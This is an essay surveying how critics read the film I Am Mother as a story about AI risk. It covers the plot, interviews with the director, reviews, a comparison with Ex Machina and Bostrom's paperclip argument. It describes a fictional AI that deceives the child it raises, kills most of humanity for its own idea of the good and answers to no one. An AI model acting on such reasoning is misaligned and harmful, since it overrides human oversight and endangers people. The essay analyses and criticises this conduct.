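# How critics have read I Am Mother as a film about AI risk

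## The film's story, its makers' interest in AI, and its reception in 2019

*I Am Mother* is a 2019 Australian science fiction thriller about an artificial intelligence that wipes out humanity and sets out to raise a better one from frozen embryos. It was Grant Sputore's first feature as director, and Michael Lloyd Green wrote the screenplay from a story he and Sputore developed together. Most of the action takes place in an underground bunker, among three unnamed characters. Rose Byrne voices Mother, a robot, and Luke Hawker plays her on screen in a suit built by the effects company Weta Workshop. Clara Rugaard plays Daughter, the girl Mother raises, and Hilary Swank plays Woman, a wounded stranger who comes to the door.

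Some critics have read the film as a story about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will seriously harm people or even cause human extinction. These readings rely heavily on the ending, in which Mother explains what she has done.

### Plot

The film opens one day after an "extinction event", in a facility that holds 63,000 human embryos and no people. Explosions still rumble outside. Mother starts up, places an embryo in an artificial womb, and holds a baby girl a day later. A montage shows the girl's childhood. When she asks why there are no other children, Mother shows her the stored embryos and says that mothers need time to learn.

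By the next date on screen, day 13,867, Daughter is a teenager. Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* calculates that almost 38 years have passed, about twice Daughter's age, so the baby in the opening scene must have been somebody else.

Daughter's schooling includes a good deal of moral philosophy. In one lesson Mother gives her a version of the transplant case, an ethical puzzle about whether a surgeon may kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs. *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix’s I Am Mother* (Travis, 2019) recounts Mother's version, in which the doctor would only have to let someone die. A sixth patient will die without treatment the doctor can provide, but the other five can be saved only with that patient's organs. Mother cites the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham for a duty to minimize the pain of the greatest number, then asks what Daughter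 would do if she were the doctor and her own organs were the match. Daughter asks whether the five are good people, since she might be dying for murderers. When Mother suggests that every human has intrinsic value, Daughter says she thought so last month, when they were studying Kant.

Mother has told Daughter that the world outside is contaminated. Daughter begins to doubt this when she finds a live mouse, which Mother burns as a precaution. Then Woman arrives at the airlock with a gunshot wound. Daughter lets her in and hides her, and Woman tells her that there is no contamination and that robots like Mother hunt people down. Mother finds them and disarms Woman. Woman refuses Mother's treatment, so Daughter takes the bullet out herself. Mother says it came from a human weapon.

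Mother now gives Daughter the exam she has been studying for, which includes a psychological test. Daughter passes, and as a reward she may choose the next embryo. She picks a boy.

Daughter also checks Mother's story and finds that the bullet from Woman's hip does not match the one Woman fired at Mother. Searching further, she discovers that she is Mother's third child, and that Mother killed the second for failing the exam and burned the body. Francisco, in *'I Am Mother' Editor Explains Ending*, writes of several dead predecessors, but The Cinemaholic's *Netflix’s I Am Mother Ending, Explained* points out that the viewer sees the remains of only one.

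Daughter tries to leave with Woman, and Mother catches them both. Daughter sets off a fire alarm as a distraction. According to *I Am Mother*, a page on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Woman then holds a knife to Daughter's throat until Mother opens the airlock. The two cross a wasteland full of robots to a beach, where Woman lives alone in a shipping container. Woman had talked of other survivors in the mines, but she fled the mines years ago and believes that everyone there is dead. Daughter goes back for her brother.

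The robots outside the bunker let Daughter through. Mother persuades her to put down her gun, gives her the newborn to hold, and reveals that she is not just this robot but the AI that controls all of them. She started the extinction because she had concluded that humanity would destroy itself unless it acquired better morals. In *I Am Mother*, a review for the *Journal of Religion & Film*, Ramji (2019) writes that Mother had decided she must destroy her creators to elevate them. Ramji traces this reasoning to Kant, while Travis traces it to Bentham. Travis's reading is more convincing, because a plan that trades billions of living people for improved successors is hard to reconcile with Kant's rule against using anyone merely as a means.

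As other robots cut through the airlock, Daughter asks Mother to trust her to raise her brother and the rest of the embryos on her own. Mother agrees, the robots stop, and Daughter shoots the robot body that brought her up. The AI survives in all the other robots. One of them follows a tracking device to the shipping container, where Mother asks Woman whether she ever wondered why she outlived everyone around her. Mother tells Woman that she has served her purpose, and the door closes on the two of them. Refinery29's *What The Twist Ending Of Netflix's I Am Mother Means* (2019) and Looper both take this to mean that Mother is about to kill Woman, but if Woman does die, it happens offscreen. In the last scene, Daughter sings to her brother and looks out over the embryos.

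Sean Lahiff, who edited the film, told Francisco that the transplant lesson sets up Mother's outlook on preserving humankind. Sputore gave a similar reason for using it instead of the better-known trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He told Reed (2019), in *Interview with Director Grant Sputore and Stars Clara Rugaard and Hilary Swank*, that the transplant case was less familiar and "maybe" closer to the film's events. The comparison is loose, because the doctor in the lesson lets a patient die, while Mother killed people who didn't need medical care. Daughter's question about whether the five patients are good people is closer to what Mother does, which is to keep the humans who meet her standard.

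### What the film leaves untold

The viewer never learns who built Mother or what they told her to do. People made her, if her remark about her creators is true. The only other clue is a line that IMDb, the online film database, quotes from the finished film: "my primary directive is to care for humanity." Mother says this to Woman while trying to win her trust. In the shooting script, Green's *I Am Mother* (2017), she then tells Daughter that humans designed the bunker as a fail-safe in case they died out, and that the existence of people outside surprises her too. The ending shows that the second statement is a lie, which makes the first less credible. The Cinemaholic concludes that Mother built the bunker and stocked it with embryos herself.

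The film also doesn't explain why Mother turned against humanity when she did, or whether she tried anything gentler first. Woman's origins are also open. Refinery29 states as fact that she was Mother's first child, whom a couple of survivors later adopted. Her apparent age fits the 38 years, and Mother's parting questions suggest the same, but Mother never says so, and Looper more carefully calls it an implication. When Reed asked Sputore whether the resemblance between Swank and Rugaard was deliberate, Sputore said a proper answer would involve spoilers.

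Some of this is deliberate, since Sputore and Green left questions for viewers to argue over, with *Inception* and *Blade Runner* as their models. But Sputore told Lines, in *Interview with I AM MOTHER Director Grant Sputore*, that he did not find the ending particularly ambiguous, because it completes Daughter's own story, in which she goes from believing what she hears to deciding for herself what is right.

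The missing instructions matter most to anyone who treats Mother as a case in AI safety. In that field, alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people want or ought to want. A misaligned optimizer competently pursues a goal that differs from what its makers intended, with harmful results. Whether Mother is one depends in part on what her makers intended, which nobody in the film knows except possibly Mother. The older idea of a benevolent dictator, a ruler with unchecked power who sincerely means the subjects well, is hard to apply for a different reason. It requires some confidence in Mother's sincerity, which is hard to have because she lies for most of the film.

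### Sputore and Green on machines and parenthood

Sputore told Fandango that when he and Green were looking for a first feature, they kept talking about two subjects: whether they were ready to be parents, and the emergence of artificial intelligence. Combining these gave them the idea of a child with a machine for a parent. At a fan convention later in 2019, in remarks published by the organizer Supanova, Sputore said he had not felt ready for children at all, because a parent has to teach another being to be good and he had "no idea" how.

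He thought programmers were in much the same position. He told Wixson (2019), in *Sundance 2019 Interview*, that AI software was developing so fast that people would soon have to decide what values to give a machine that makes its own choices, and that this was "not wildly different" from what a parent faces. The comparison helps explain the film, which shows Mother teaching Daughter right from wrong but leaves open who taught Mother.

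When Lines asked how realistic he wanted the technology to be, Sputore named the one-day pregnancy as the most fantastic thing in the film. He defended it by saying that AI threatens to be "orders of magnitude smarter than humans". He compared people beside such an AI to dogs who think they are clever because they can do tricks. People would understand what the machines could do no better than a dog understands how to make a mobile phone. His comparison was about ability and included no prediction of whether the machines would treat people kindly.

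His best-known remark on danger comes from the Q&A after the premiere. He said that everyone watches the news and worries about humanity's prospects, and that robots will either save us from that or speed it up. Three outlets reported the remark in slightly different words. Duke Chronicle's *Sundance 2019* (2019) gives the two outcomes equal weight. Deseret News and Museum of the Moving Image's *I Am Mother At Sundance* both have him say that robots will "probably" expedite it, which makes the darker outcome sound more likely. In all three versions, humanity is in trouble before the robots arrive, which is also Mother's premise. He called the film a "discussion and rumination" on the matter.

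### Release and reviews

The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Park City, Utah, on 25 January 2019. The Sundance Institute's programme note presented it as a film about "the imminent age of autonomous and moral machines". Netflix bought the US rights soon afterwards and released the film on 7 June 2019.

Reviews were favourable, though the film scored higher on Rotten Tomatoes than on Metacritic. Rotten Tomatoes gives *I Am Mother* 89 percent from 79 reviews, the same score as in 2021, when the site had counted 75. Metacritic gives it 64 out of 100, based on 16 critics. The Rotten Tomatoes score is the percentage of professional reviews that are positive, so a lukewarm recommendation counts for as much as a rave. Metacritic converts each review to a mark out of 100 and takes a weighted average. A film that most critics mildly like will therefore score very well on Rotten Tomatoes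 but only fairly on Metacritic. IMDb reproduces the Metacritic score and nine of the 16 marks. The highest of the nine is 79 (IGN), the lowest is 40 (*The Hollywood Reporter*), and the other seven are between 58 and 70.

Critics differed more over the film's ideas than in the scores they gave it. Amy Nicholson of *Variety*, who gave it 60, saw a good-looking allegory with fewer ideas than it pretended to have. Luke Buckmaster of *The Guardian* also gave it 60 and valued how it upends the usual relation of parent and child. The Duke Chronicle's reviewer saw a film about dependence, in which people who rely on technology for knowledge and company have in effect become its children. Some reviewers hardly considered AI. Travis, who teaches philosophy of religion, was surprised that nobody had mentioned the film's respect for unborn life, and Ramji read it as a contest between religion, which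 Woman practises and which leaves her selfish, and the ethics that Mother teaches.

Critics who read *I Am Mother* as a statement about artificial intelligence repeatedly disagree on three questions. The first is whether it adds anything to earlier AI films, above all *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's thriller about an android who tricks her way out of a research compound. Sputore says *Ex Machina* did not exist when he and Green began writing. The second is whether Mother is a well-meaning ruler or a machine with the wrong goal. The third is whether the film, whose director says Mother "loves humanity", approves of her plan to kill the existing human race and replace it with people she has raised to a higher standard.

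## Comparisons with Ex Machina and other AI films

Most reviewers of *I Am Mother* compared it with earlier films. Some thought it was a patchwork of them, and others thought it had something original, usually Mother herself. Reviewers in both groups treated *Ex Machina* as the standard for a small, clever film about AI. In that film, Nathan, the head of a technology company, brings Caleb, a young programmer, to his remote house to test Ava, an android Nathan has built. Ava persuades Caleb to help her escape, kills Nathan with another android's help, and leaves Caleb locked inside.

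### The charge of unoriginality

Ruimy (2019) gave the bluntest verdict in *‘I Am Mother’ Uses Post-Apocalyptic Tropes and A.I. Cliches*, writing that the film would not seem fresh to anyone who knew *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Prometheus*. He had seen it at Sundance but put off reviewing it until the Netflix release, mostly because he thought it brought nothing new to the genre. The Playlist, in *Hilary Swank Can’t Save The You’ve Seen It All Before* (2019), compared the world outside the bunker to *Terminator Salvation* and wondered how the screenplay had made the Black List, an annual survey of the film industry's favourite unproduced scripts. The Film Stage admired the robot but found the rest a mess of "tropes better exercised elsewhere". Amy Nicholson of *Variety* also called the film derivative, though more warmly, and described it as James Cameron crossed with Ridley Scott.

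The Playlist and The Film Stage complained mainly about the plot and scenery, but a film can borrow both and still have a new idea about AI. Ruimy objected to the idea itself, which he took as one more warning about accepting robots as "one of us". However, his summary stops at Woman's claim that the robots mean harm, and he doesn't discuss why Mother kills people, which Sputore considers new.

One of Ruimy's examples, *I, Robot* (2004), is still awkward for Sputore because it shows that a robot harming people for humanity's good was not new in 2019. In that film, a central computer called VIKI takes over a whole line of household robots because it has concluded that people will destroy themselves unless something restrains them. Mother has the same worry and also controls many bodies. But VIKI wants to keep the existing humans under guard, while Mother replaces them by bringing up a child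 and teaching her moral philosophy, and a robot acting as a parent in this way was much less familiar.

Two critics thought the film wasted its premise. Robertson (2019), in *The Verge*'s review *Netflix’s I Am Mother is a slow, tense movie*, found that every revelation made the story more like other dystopian films. Robertson was most disappointed by Daughter, who grows up ashamed of being human because people "ruined everything", but is only blandly curious when she meets her first real person. Don Kaye, in Den of Geek's *I Am Mother Review*, thought Daughter was too much like an average teenager for someone raised underground by a robot, and said that Sputore and Green had not explored their subject the way Alex Garland might have.

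This criticism is more serious than the complaint that the film borrows scenes. Mother's plan assumes that an AI can raise better people than people can, and if Daughter is much like anyone else her age, the film does little to show whether that is true. A defender could reply that Daughter takes in a wounded stranger and later goes back for her brother, and that an ordinary, decent girl may be just what Mother wanted.

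### The case for a distinct idea

Sarah El-Mahmoud paid the film its best-known compliment in CinemaBlend's *I Am Mother Review*, where she called it "Netflix's own Ex Machina". She had just praised science fiction films that tell one complete story instead of setting up a series, so the comparison is at least partly about form. On AI, she connected the film to the question of how a machine should decide who lives and who dies, which engineers of self-driving cars have had to face. But she thought the film had about twice as many themes as it needed, and the third act underwhelmed her.

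Other admirers also conceded that the film draws on familiar material. SlashFilm's *'I Am Mother' Review* gave it nine out of ten for executing "a familiar premise" almost perfectly. Fandango (2019) praised it for combining the brains of *Ex Machina* with the grit of *The Terminator*. Reed wrote in Hammer to Nail that the film "rises above its pastiche". Ioncinema's review went further than most, saying the film covered familiar ground on a more impressive intellectual scale than many of its predecessors.

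Nearly all the critics recognised elements from other films, but they disagreed over whether Mother made up for them. According to Rolling Stone India's *‘I Am Mother’ Review*, it is hard for a while to tell where she belongs among cinema's bad robots. SlashFilm compared her with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because both can be sensitive and dangerous. It also compared her expressive lights with the robot in *WALL-E*.

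Sputore himself has made the strongest claim for the film's originality. He told Reed that it was "very intentionally a response" to stories in which robots attack people because they see them as a threat. In Cinenus' *Talking Love and Robots with the Director of 'I Am Mother'* (2019), an interview reposted from Film School Rejects, he said that most movie robots worry about themselves or the survival of their own kind, whereas Mother wants to do right by humans. That motive distinguishes her from Ava and the Terminator, but not from VIKI.

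### Seitz on plot and psychology

The critic Matt Zoller Seitz made the most detailed case for *Ex Machina* as the better film. He found the premise of *I Am Mother* morally and philosophically rich and counted Mother among science fiction's memorable robots, but he complained that Sputore and Green kept adding plot twists instead of developing character, theme and the world they had invented.

Seitz thought the film spends a long time establishing that Mother is kind, although no viewer will believe that a robot with a combat droid's body and a single staring eye is harmless. He also thought it brings Woman in late and hardly develops her as a rival for Daughter's affection. In his view, the film then makes the little rivalry there was matter even less by hinting that Woman was an earlier child in Mother's scheme. He sometimes felt that scenes of suspense and violence in the second half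 were there to fill time and make a story about three characters seem bigger.

Like *I Am Mother*, *Ex Machina* has a small cast and one main location, and ends in bloodshed. Seitz thought the film justified its violence dramatically, because every violent act follows from the psychology of the person who commits it. Ava's killing of Nathan supports his view, since the audience has watched her learn that Nathan built her, imprisoned her and means to replace her.

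Mother's worst act is less well motivated, because the audience never sees her decide on it. This criticism of the drama is hard to answer. The omission also limits what the film can contribute on AI risk, since viewers would most want to follow the step from caring about humanity to killing nearly all of it. Seitz believed that with fewer twists the film might have become an unsettling study of artificial minds and of whether a machine's feelings can be called fake when they drive its actions as a person's would.

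### Ava and Mother as dangerous machines

*Ex Machina* is about an AI's escape. Ava starts with one body in a locked room and needs a human to open the doors. The film ends soon after she reaches the outside world, before showing what she will do there. *I Am Mother* begins after the AI has taken over, and it never explains how Mother came to control the other robots. It therefore shows less than *Ex Machina* about how an AI might gain power, but more about what an AI might do with it.

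Sputore was aware of part of this contrast. He told Lines that films with a few characters in one location usually end with somebody walking out of the front door, and called *Ex Machina* one of the classiest examples. He wanted to break the pattern by showing the world outside. According to *‘I Am Mother’ Director Grant Sputore on Creating That Amazing Robot* (Pearson, 2019), that world changed from draft to draft. One version was too close to *Mad Max* and another to *I Am Legend*. Once Sputore and Green had introduced the idea that Mother was restarting the planet, they settled on burned land that she is rebuilding.

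The two machines also want different things. Ava wants to leave the house, and she kills one of the two men there and abandons the other. As far as the audience knows, she has no plans for anyone else. Mother's violence is on a far larger scale because she cares about people and has a view of what all of humanity ought to be.

Ava in *Ex Machina* and Mother in *I Am Mother* both get their way by deceiving someone young who is inclined to trust them. Ava has about a week and relies heavily on Caleb's attraction to her, while Mother has had Daughter's whole life. Pete Wright and Andy Nelson, who host a film podcast published by TruStory FM, pointed out that Ava is overtly sexualised while Mother's body is purely functional, down to the heated pads for holding a baby. Wright wondered what a film gives up when its robot isn't desirable. *I Am Mother* relies instead on a child's dependence, which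 may be the stronger hold because a child has little to check a parent's word against.

Sputore told Reed he liked to think that Mother shares as much information as possible and lets Daughter watch anything she wants. This seems at odds with Mother's lie about contamination, but both can be true, because Daughter can watch decades of talk shows and still be wrong about what is outside.

*I Am Mother* also reverses who watches whom in *Ex Machina*. Nathan watches Ava, who causes power cuts so that she can speak to Caleb unobserved. In *I Am Mother*, the AI watches the human, who waits for it to recharge before she searches for evidence. Nelson noticed the resemblance to *Ex Machina* when Mother realizes this and starts recording what happens while she is asleep.

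The films also differ in how much they show of the AI's maker. *Ex Machina* shows Nathan's vanity and cruelty throughout, so it is partly about the kind of person who might build such a machine. Mother's makers are never shown, though Sputore told Pearson he wanted a voice polished enough for a "mega-corporation" to have chosen it, which suggests he imagined a company had made her.

### One body or many

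Robertson thought Mother's body was the film's best departure from convention. Powerful AIs in films tend to be bodiless and present everywhere, but Mother is a heavy machine that charges down corridors, and the audience cannot be sure how much she hears or sees. Robertson's description fits most of the film. Mother has to plug herself in at night, Daughter can hide a person from her for a while, and Daughter uses one of Mother's detached hands to open locked drawers.

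At the end of *I Am Mother*, Mother reveals that she controls all the robots, so she is close to being everywhere, though she still acts through bodies. When Daughter shoots her, the AI loses only one machine out of many. Seitz considered this the script's cleverest twist, since films so often let the hero disable a whole army by killing its leader. It also addresses the doubts of The Playlist's reviewer, who found it hard to believe that Mother was so dangerous or that nobody could stop her, and joked that she "ain't that tall". Ava in *Ex Machina*, by contrast, has only one body, and Nathan could have ended the danger by switching her off in time.

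Seitz noticed that the revelation also creates a problem. Mother presses a metal finger into Woman's wound to make her say where the other survivors are, but if Mother has been letting Woman live for years as part of a plan, it is unclear why she needs to torture her to find out. An AI with machines all over the landscape probably would not have to ask, as a single robot in a bunker would. The film's suspense depends on Mother's limits, and its final surprise removes most of them. Robertson's point therefore fits how the film looks and feels better than it fits the kind of AI the film turns out to be about.

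### Which came first

Sputore says he loves *Ex Machina*, but he told Cinenus that it was a "constant point of reference" for what to avoid, and that he wanted the bunker and the robot to look as different from it as possible. He told Pearson that most robot films are really android films, partly because it is cheaper to hire an actor and ask the audience to imagine the gears. He based Mother on Atlas, a walking robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, and studied *WALL-E* and *Chappie* to see how a machine's face could show emotion. In the finished film, Mother looks very different from Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*.

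The dates are less clear because he has given two accounts. In the Cinenus interview, he said *Ex Machina* came out after he and Green had "done this script". He told Lines only that the film did not exist when they started writing, and that it became an inspiration along the way.

*Ex Machina* had its first screening in London in December 2014 and opened in British cinemas in January 2015 and American ones that April. The script of *I Am Mother* made the Black List in 2016. Sputore told Reed that the script took about a year to write, and that after they sent it out they were on a "bullet train" to making the film. This suggests that they hadn't finished it before December 2014, since more than a year would then have passed before it made the list. They may well have started it by then, but its place on the list shows only that it was in circulation in 2016. Green's shooting script dates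 from 2017, so there was plenty of time to revise with *Ex Machina* in mind.

Being first would answer only a small part of the criticism, because the critics who called the film a patchwork were mostly thinking of much older films, such as *The Terminator* and *Alien*. Sputore readily names both as influences.

### The Next Reel's series on AI films

Wright and Nelson returned to the comparison in 2026, when TruStory FM's *The Next Reel Film Podcast* covered *I Am Mother* in a series called Thinking Machines. The episode came out on 23 April, a week after one on *Ex Machina*. The series had opened with *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), followed by *Demon Seed* and *Her*. *Colossus* is about a defence computer that controls America's nuclear weapons, and TruStory FM describes the computer as frightening because it does not malfunction.

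Both hosts expected a poor film but gave it four stars. They found Mother more unsettling than the other machines in the series because she sincerely cares about people. The episode notes credit Wright with asking: if *Ex Machina* is about whether an AI deserves freedom, is *I Am Mother* about whether an AI's love justifies control? What people might owe a machine is a separate question from what a machine might be entitled to do to people, so a viewer could sympathise with Ava's wish to leave and still deny that Mother has any right to rule.

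Nelson wondered what Mother's rule would be like. It might resemble *Colossus*, where people resent the computer they must obey, or *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, where an alien visitor describes a society that accepts robots as its police. The people Daughter raises might accept Mother's supervision without question. Nelson thought humanity would eventually stop needing Mother, but he doubted she would recognise when that happened.

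## Whether Mother is a benevolent dictator or a misaligned optimizer

Critics who discuss why Mother kills people mostly give one of two explanations. Some think she is pursuing a goal regardless of the harm it causes, which would make her a misaligned optimizer. Others think she does care about people but has too much power over them, which would make her something like a benevolent dictator. The critics don't use these terms themselves, but the distinction matters to anyone who takes the film as a warning, because engineers might hope to correct a mistaken goal, while a well-meaning ruler could be dangerous even with the right one.

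### The paperclip comparison

Robertson opens the *Verge* review by observing that a fictional AI that "goes rogue" is often "working exactly as intended". In Robertson's examples, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, and one asked to save the planet decides that humans are the greatest threat. Robertson places *I Am Mother* in this tradition and thinks it is really about how robots will probably destroy us, "and we'll have only ourselves to blame".

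The paperclip machine comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in a 2003 paper and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People's bodies contain atoms it could use, and people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. So even without any hostility toward them, it has reason to deceive them while it is weak, to acquire as much power as it can, and eventually to get rid of them. Bostrom argued that intelligence does not guarantee good values, and that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could do much the same things as one whose goal was to conquer the world.

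A machine that destroys the world to make paperclips follows its instructions exactly but does not do what was intended, since whoever gave the instructions presumably wanted the world to survive. This gap between instruction and intention is what makes the machine misaligned, though Robertson's wording blurs it.

Much of Mother's conduct fits the comparison. She controls so many robots that nobody can stop her by destroying one. She lies when the truth would get in the way of her plan. When a child fails the exam, she kills the child and starts again with another embryo.

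The literary scholar Amelia DeFalco makes the fullest case for seeing Mother as something close to a misaligned optimizer, although DeFalco doesn't use the vocabulary of AI safety. In *Reading Robots*, an article on what robot designers can learn from fiction, DeFalco (2025) attributes a "cruel consequentialism" to Mother, who judges actions only by their results and accepts any amount of suffering to keep the species going. DeFalco distinguishes caring for someone from caring about them. Mother feeds, teaches and soothes Daughter, but would withdraw all of this if Daughter failed to meet her criteria. She values the species but cannot see the value of an individual. DeFalco also thinks that raising a child has no effect on Mother's "absolutist programming", and blames the film's crisis on a robot that misinterprets the function its designers gave it.

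The comparison with a paperclip maximizer is weaker when it comes to what Mother wants, because most people would also like humanity to survive and behave better. Sci-Fi Bloggers' *I Am Mother: Twisting Subversions* sums up the plot as an AI that wanted to help humans and decided that the best way was to kill them, which puts the fault in her method rather than her wish to help. In TV Guide's *I Am Mother Review*, Jordan Hoffman wondered half-jokingly whether "the cold pursuit of predetermined goals by an unstoppable force" might be humanity's only hope in an emergency. He had a point, because the persistence that makes a paperclip maximizer frightening would be welcome in a machine trying to do the right thing. Mother's single-mindedness does not by itself show that her goal is wrong.

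### The case that Mother cares

Several commentators largely accept Mother's affection as real. Loud and Clear's *I Am Mother: Film Review* describes her as "unusually kind", with extraordinary patience and motherly gestures. Seitz doubts that a machine's feelings should be called fake, which is a good defence of this view. Mother rocks the baby, teaches the girl to dance and worries when the girl is in danger, so she has feelings if feelings are whatever makes someone behave this way.

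Wright and Nelson of TruStory FM were uneasy at Mother's sincerity, and C. S. Lewis gave a reason for such unease in an essay on punishment. He argued that a robber baron might be a better ruler than a reformer who torments people for their own good, because the baron's greed may at some point be satisfied, while the reformer has a clear conscience and no reason to stop. Mother is in the reformer's position. She has killed billions of people, and she calmly tells Daughter that she did it for humanity's sake.

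On the dictator reading, Mother could have exactly the goal her makers wanted. The objection is that nobody chose her to decide who deserves to live, nobody can overrule her, and the people she harms cannot appeal. These are old objections to dictators. Even a wise dictator will sometimes be wrong, and may never find out without critics or rivals.

The ending can support either reading. Mother lets Daughter take charge of the embryos and shoot the robot that raised her, which looks like a parent letting go. But Mother still controls all her other bodies, so Daughter runs the bunker only as long as Mother allows it.

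The same difficulty arises with a proposal for real AI systems. In 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that companies should give their models "maternal instincts" to keep them from threatening humanity (Rogelberg, 2025). He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Hinton was not talking about the film, but the humans in it can't fire Mother either. *I Am Mother* shows what could go wrong if an AI had something like maternal instincts but the wrong idea of what was good for its children.

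### Goal, means and accountability

If Mother is a misaligned optimizer, something is wrong with her goal, whereas if she is a benevolent dictator, the goal may be fine and the fault is that she answers to nobody. Critics can also accept the goal and condemn only her means, as the Sci-Fi Bloggers summary more or less does. The film contains evidence for each view.

The child Mother killed is the best evidence that her goal itself is wrong. Ramji ends her review by asking how many children Mother raised and killed to produce one she considered "worthy of existence". Mother killed the child for failing an exam, which she wouldn't have done if she cared about that child. If she instead cares about humanity as a whole and is willing to sacrifice individuals for it, then she loves a standard that people have to meet, and DeFalco is right to call the project eugenicist. It would be objectionable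 even if Mother carried it out painlessly.

Her lies are harder to interpret. According to Ramji, Mother tells Daughter that she has never lied to her, but her story about contamination is false. Bostrom's argument implies that an AI will deceive people who might interfere with its goal. But parents also lie to children to keep them safe, and governments lie to the public for what they believe are good reasons. Robertson points out that Mother and Woman both tell half-truths about their motives, so lying doesn't distinguish the machine from the human either. The lies do show that Daughter had no chance to question the plan while she was growing up. She was the only person who could have objected, and Mother hid everything she would have needed to know.

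Mother's treatment of Woman counts heavily against her benevolence. If she kept Woman alive for years to test Daughter, she used a suffering person as a tool and got rid of her afterwards. A benevolent ruler means her subjects well, and Woman is one of them. Robertson thinks that Woman also "justifies Mother's concerns about humanity", and Woman does lie and put a knife to Daughter's throat. But she has spent her life in the ruins of a world that Mother destroyed, with robots hunting people down, so her actions are poor evidence of what humanity would have done if Mother had left it alone.

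The missing instructions are a problem mainly for those who think Mother is misaligned. DeFalco takes her founding directive to be the survival of humankind, while Ramji reports that Mother says she was made to care for humanity, or to help it. An AI that kills nearly everyone has failed to care for people, but it could still be obeying an order to ensure the species survives. Ioncinema's reviewer suggests that humans may have devised the bunker as a failsafe in which robots would bring back the "right" kind of human. In that case the selection was the makers' idea and Mother is doing at least part of what they wanted, though they may not have wanted her to cause the extinction.

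The film doesn't settle whether Mother departed from her makers' intentions, though it is plausible that she did. The objection to her unchecked power applies whether she misread her instructions, followed them or made up her own. The dead child and Woman suggest that her goal is also bad by ordinary moral standards, which is easier to show than that it differs from what her makers intended.

### Would the plan work even on Mother's terms?

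Mother justifies her actions by saying that humanity was going to destroy itself. A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether she is right. Its figures are invented for illustration and don't come from the film or its critics.

Let N be the number of people alive and F the number who could live in the future. Let p be the chance that humanity destroys itself if Mother does nothing, and q the chance that her plan works. Assume that a collapse would cost only the future people, and that all lives count equally. If Mother carries out the plan, the N people die and the expected number of future lives is qF. If she does nothing, the N people live and the expected total is N + (1 − p)F. Counting lives alone, the plan is better if

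qF > N + (1 − p)F.

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that 100 billion could follow them, and that Mother's plan has a 90 percent chance of success. The plan is then worth 90 billion lives. Doing nothing is worth 58 billion if humanity's chance of self-destruction is 50 percent and 98 billion if it is 10 percent, so the plan is better only if that chance is above 18 percent. Mother never shows Daughter how she estimated it, so viewers have only her word for the figure.

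The assumption about q is generous too. At least one of Daughter's two predecessors failed. *Raised by Robots* (DeFalco and Dolezal, 2023), a chapter on artificial wombs and robot childcare in fiction, cites research showing that infants deprived of touch suffer severe emotional and developmental harm. The film pays little attention to touch apart from a warm blanket for the newborn, and Daughter learns kindness from Mother's voice and ballet from videos. DeFalco and Dolezal object that she still grows up to be a perfectly normal young woman. If real children raised this way would not grow up normal, a plan to raise 63,000 of them has a much lower chance of success than 90 percent.

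The comparison also leaves out Mother's alternatives. If she had left everyone alive and tried to restrain or reform humanity, with a chance r of securing the same future, that choice would be worth N + rF. This is more than the value of a plan with a 90 percent chance of success whenever r is above 82 percent. To justify the killing, Mother would have to know that humanity was in danger and that every less violent option was clearly worse.

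The arithmetic is more disturbing if the future population is larger. With 10 trillion future people instead of 100 billion, the break-even point falls from 18 percent to just over 10 percent. The deaths of 8 billion people then barely affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether humanity is more likely to fail than the plan is.

Many ethicists would reject counting lives as a justification even if Mother had every number right. In the usual version of the transplant case, a surgeon can save five patients only by killing someone for their organs. Counting lives favours the killing, but most people think it would be murder. A common explanation is that people have a right not to be killed, which a larger benefit to others does not cancel. Another is that the surgeon would be using the victim as a supply of organs. Both apply to Mother, and her case is weaker than the surgeon's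 in one respect, because the five patients already exist and will die without help, whereas most of the people she wants to create do not exist yet. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether such people ever come to exist, but even someone who thinks it matters a great deal can deny that anyone may kill for it.

Even someone who accepts the count has a reason to forbid the killing. An agent that kills whenever it estimates that killing is justified will sometimes kill because its estimate is wrong. Nobody was there to check Mother's reasoning beforehand, and she could not have undone the extinction if she had later found a mistake.

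### Scholars and AI researchers

AI safety researchers seem to have written very little about *I Am Mother*, though it deals with questions they work on. Most of the scholarship comes from the humanities and focuses on other subjects. Ramji writes about religion, and DeFalco and Dolezal write about care and the body. The Australian film magazine *Metro* published an essay on the film for use in schools. According to *Artificial Inheritance*, the Education Shop page that sells the essay, the film raises questions about machines but "more immediately" about the environmental crisis. This reading better explains why Mother thought humanity was finished, since the evidence would be familiar to the audience.

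The film appears in one piece of AI research, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which set out to test whether current AI models would make better decisions than the machines of science fiction. A language model listed 824 films, series, novels and science books in which an AI or robot does something good or bad. It then described the decisions in each from memory and made up alternatives, producing 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. *I Am Mother* is on the list, but the paper reports no result for it. Three people judged the answers to only 51 of the questions, which came from six other works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

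On the answers where all the human judges agreed, the fictional machines had done what people wanted 21.2 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the judges 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when the researchers gave it their best set of written rules. When they told the model to swap good and bad, its score fell to 23.3 percent without rules but was still 92.3 percent with a much longer set of rules. These results measure how the model judges behaviour in a story and don't show what a model would do if it had Mother's power.

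Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the paperclip scenario is unlikely, because an AI that misunderstood its instructions so badly would probably not be capable enough to take over. But Bostrom's worry was about what an AI wants, and an AI can know what its makers meant without wanting the same thing. Mother illustrates this, since she kills people even though she understands human morality well enough to teach it.

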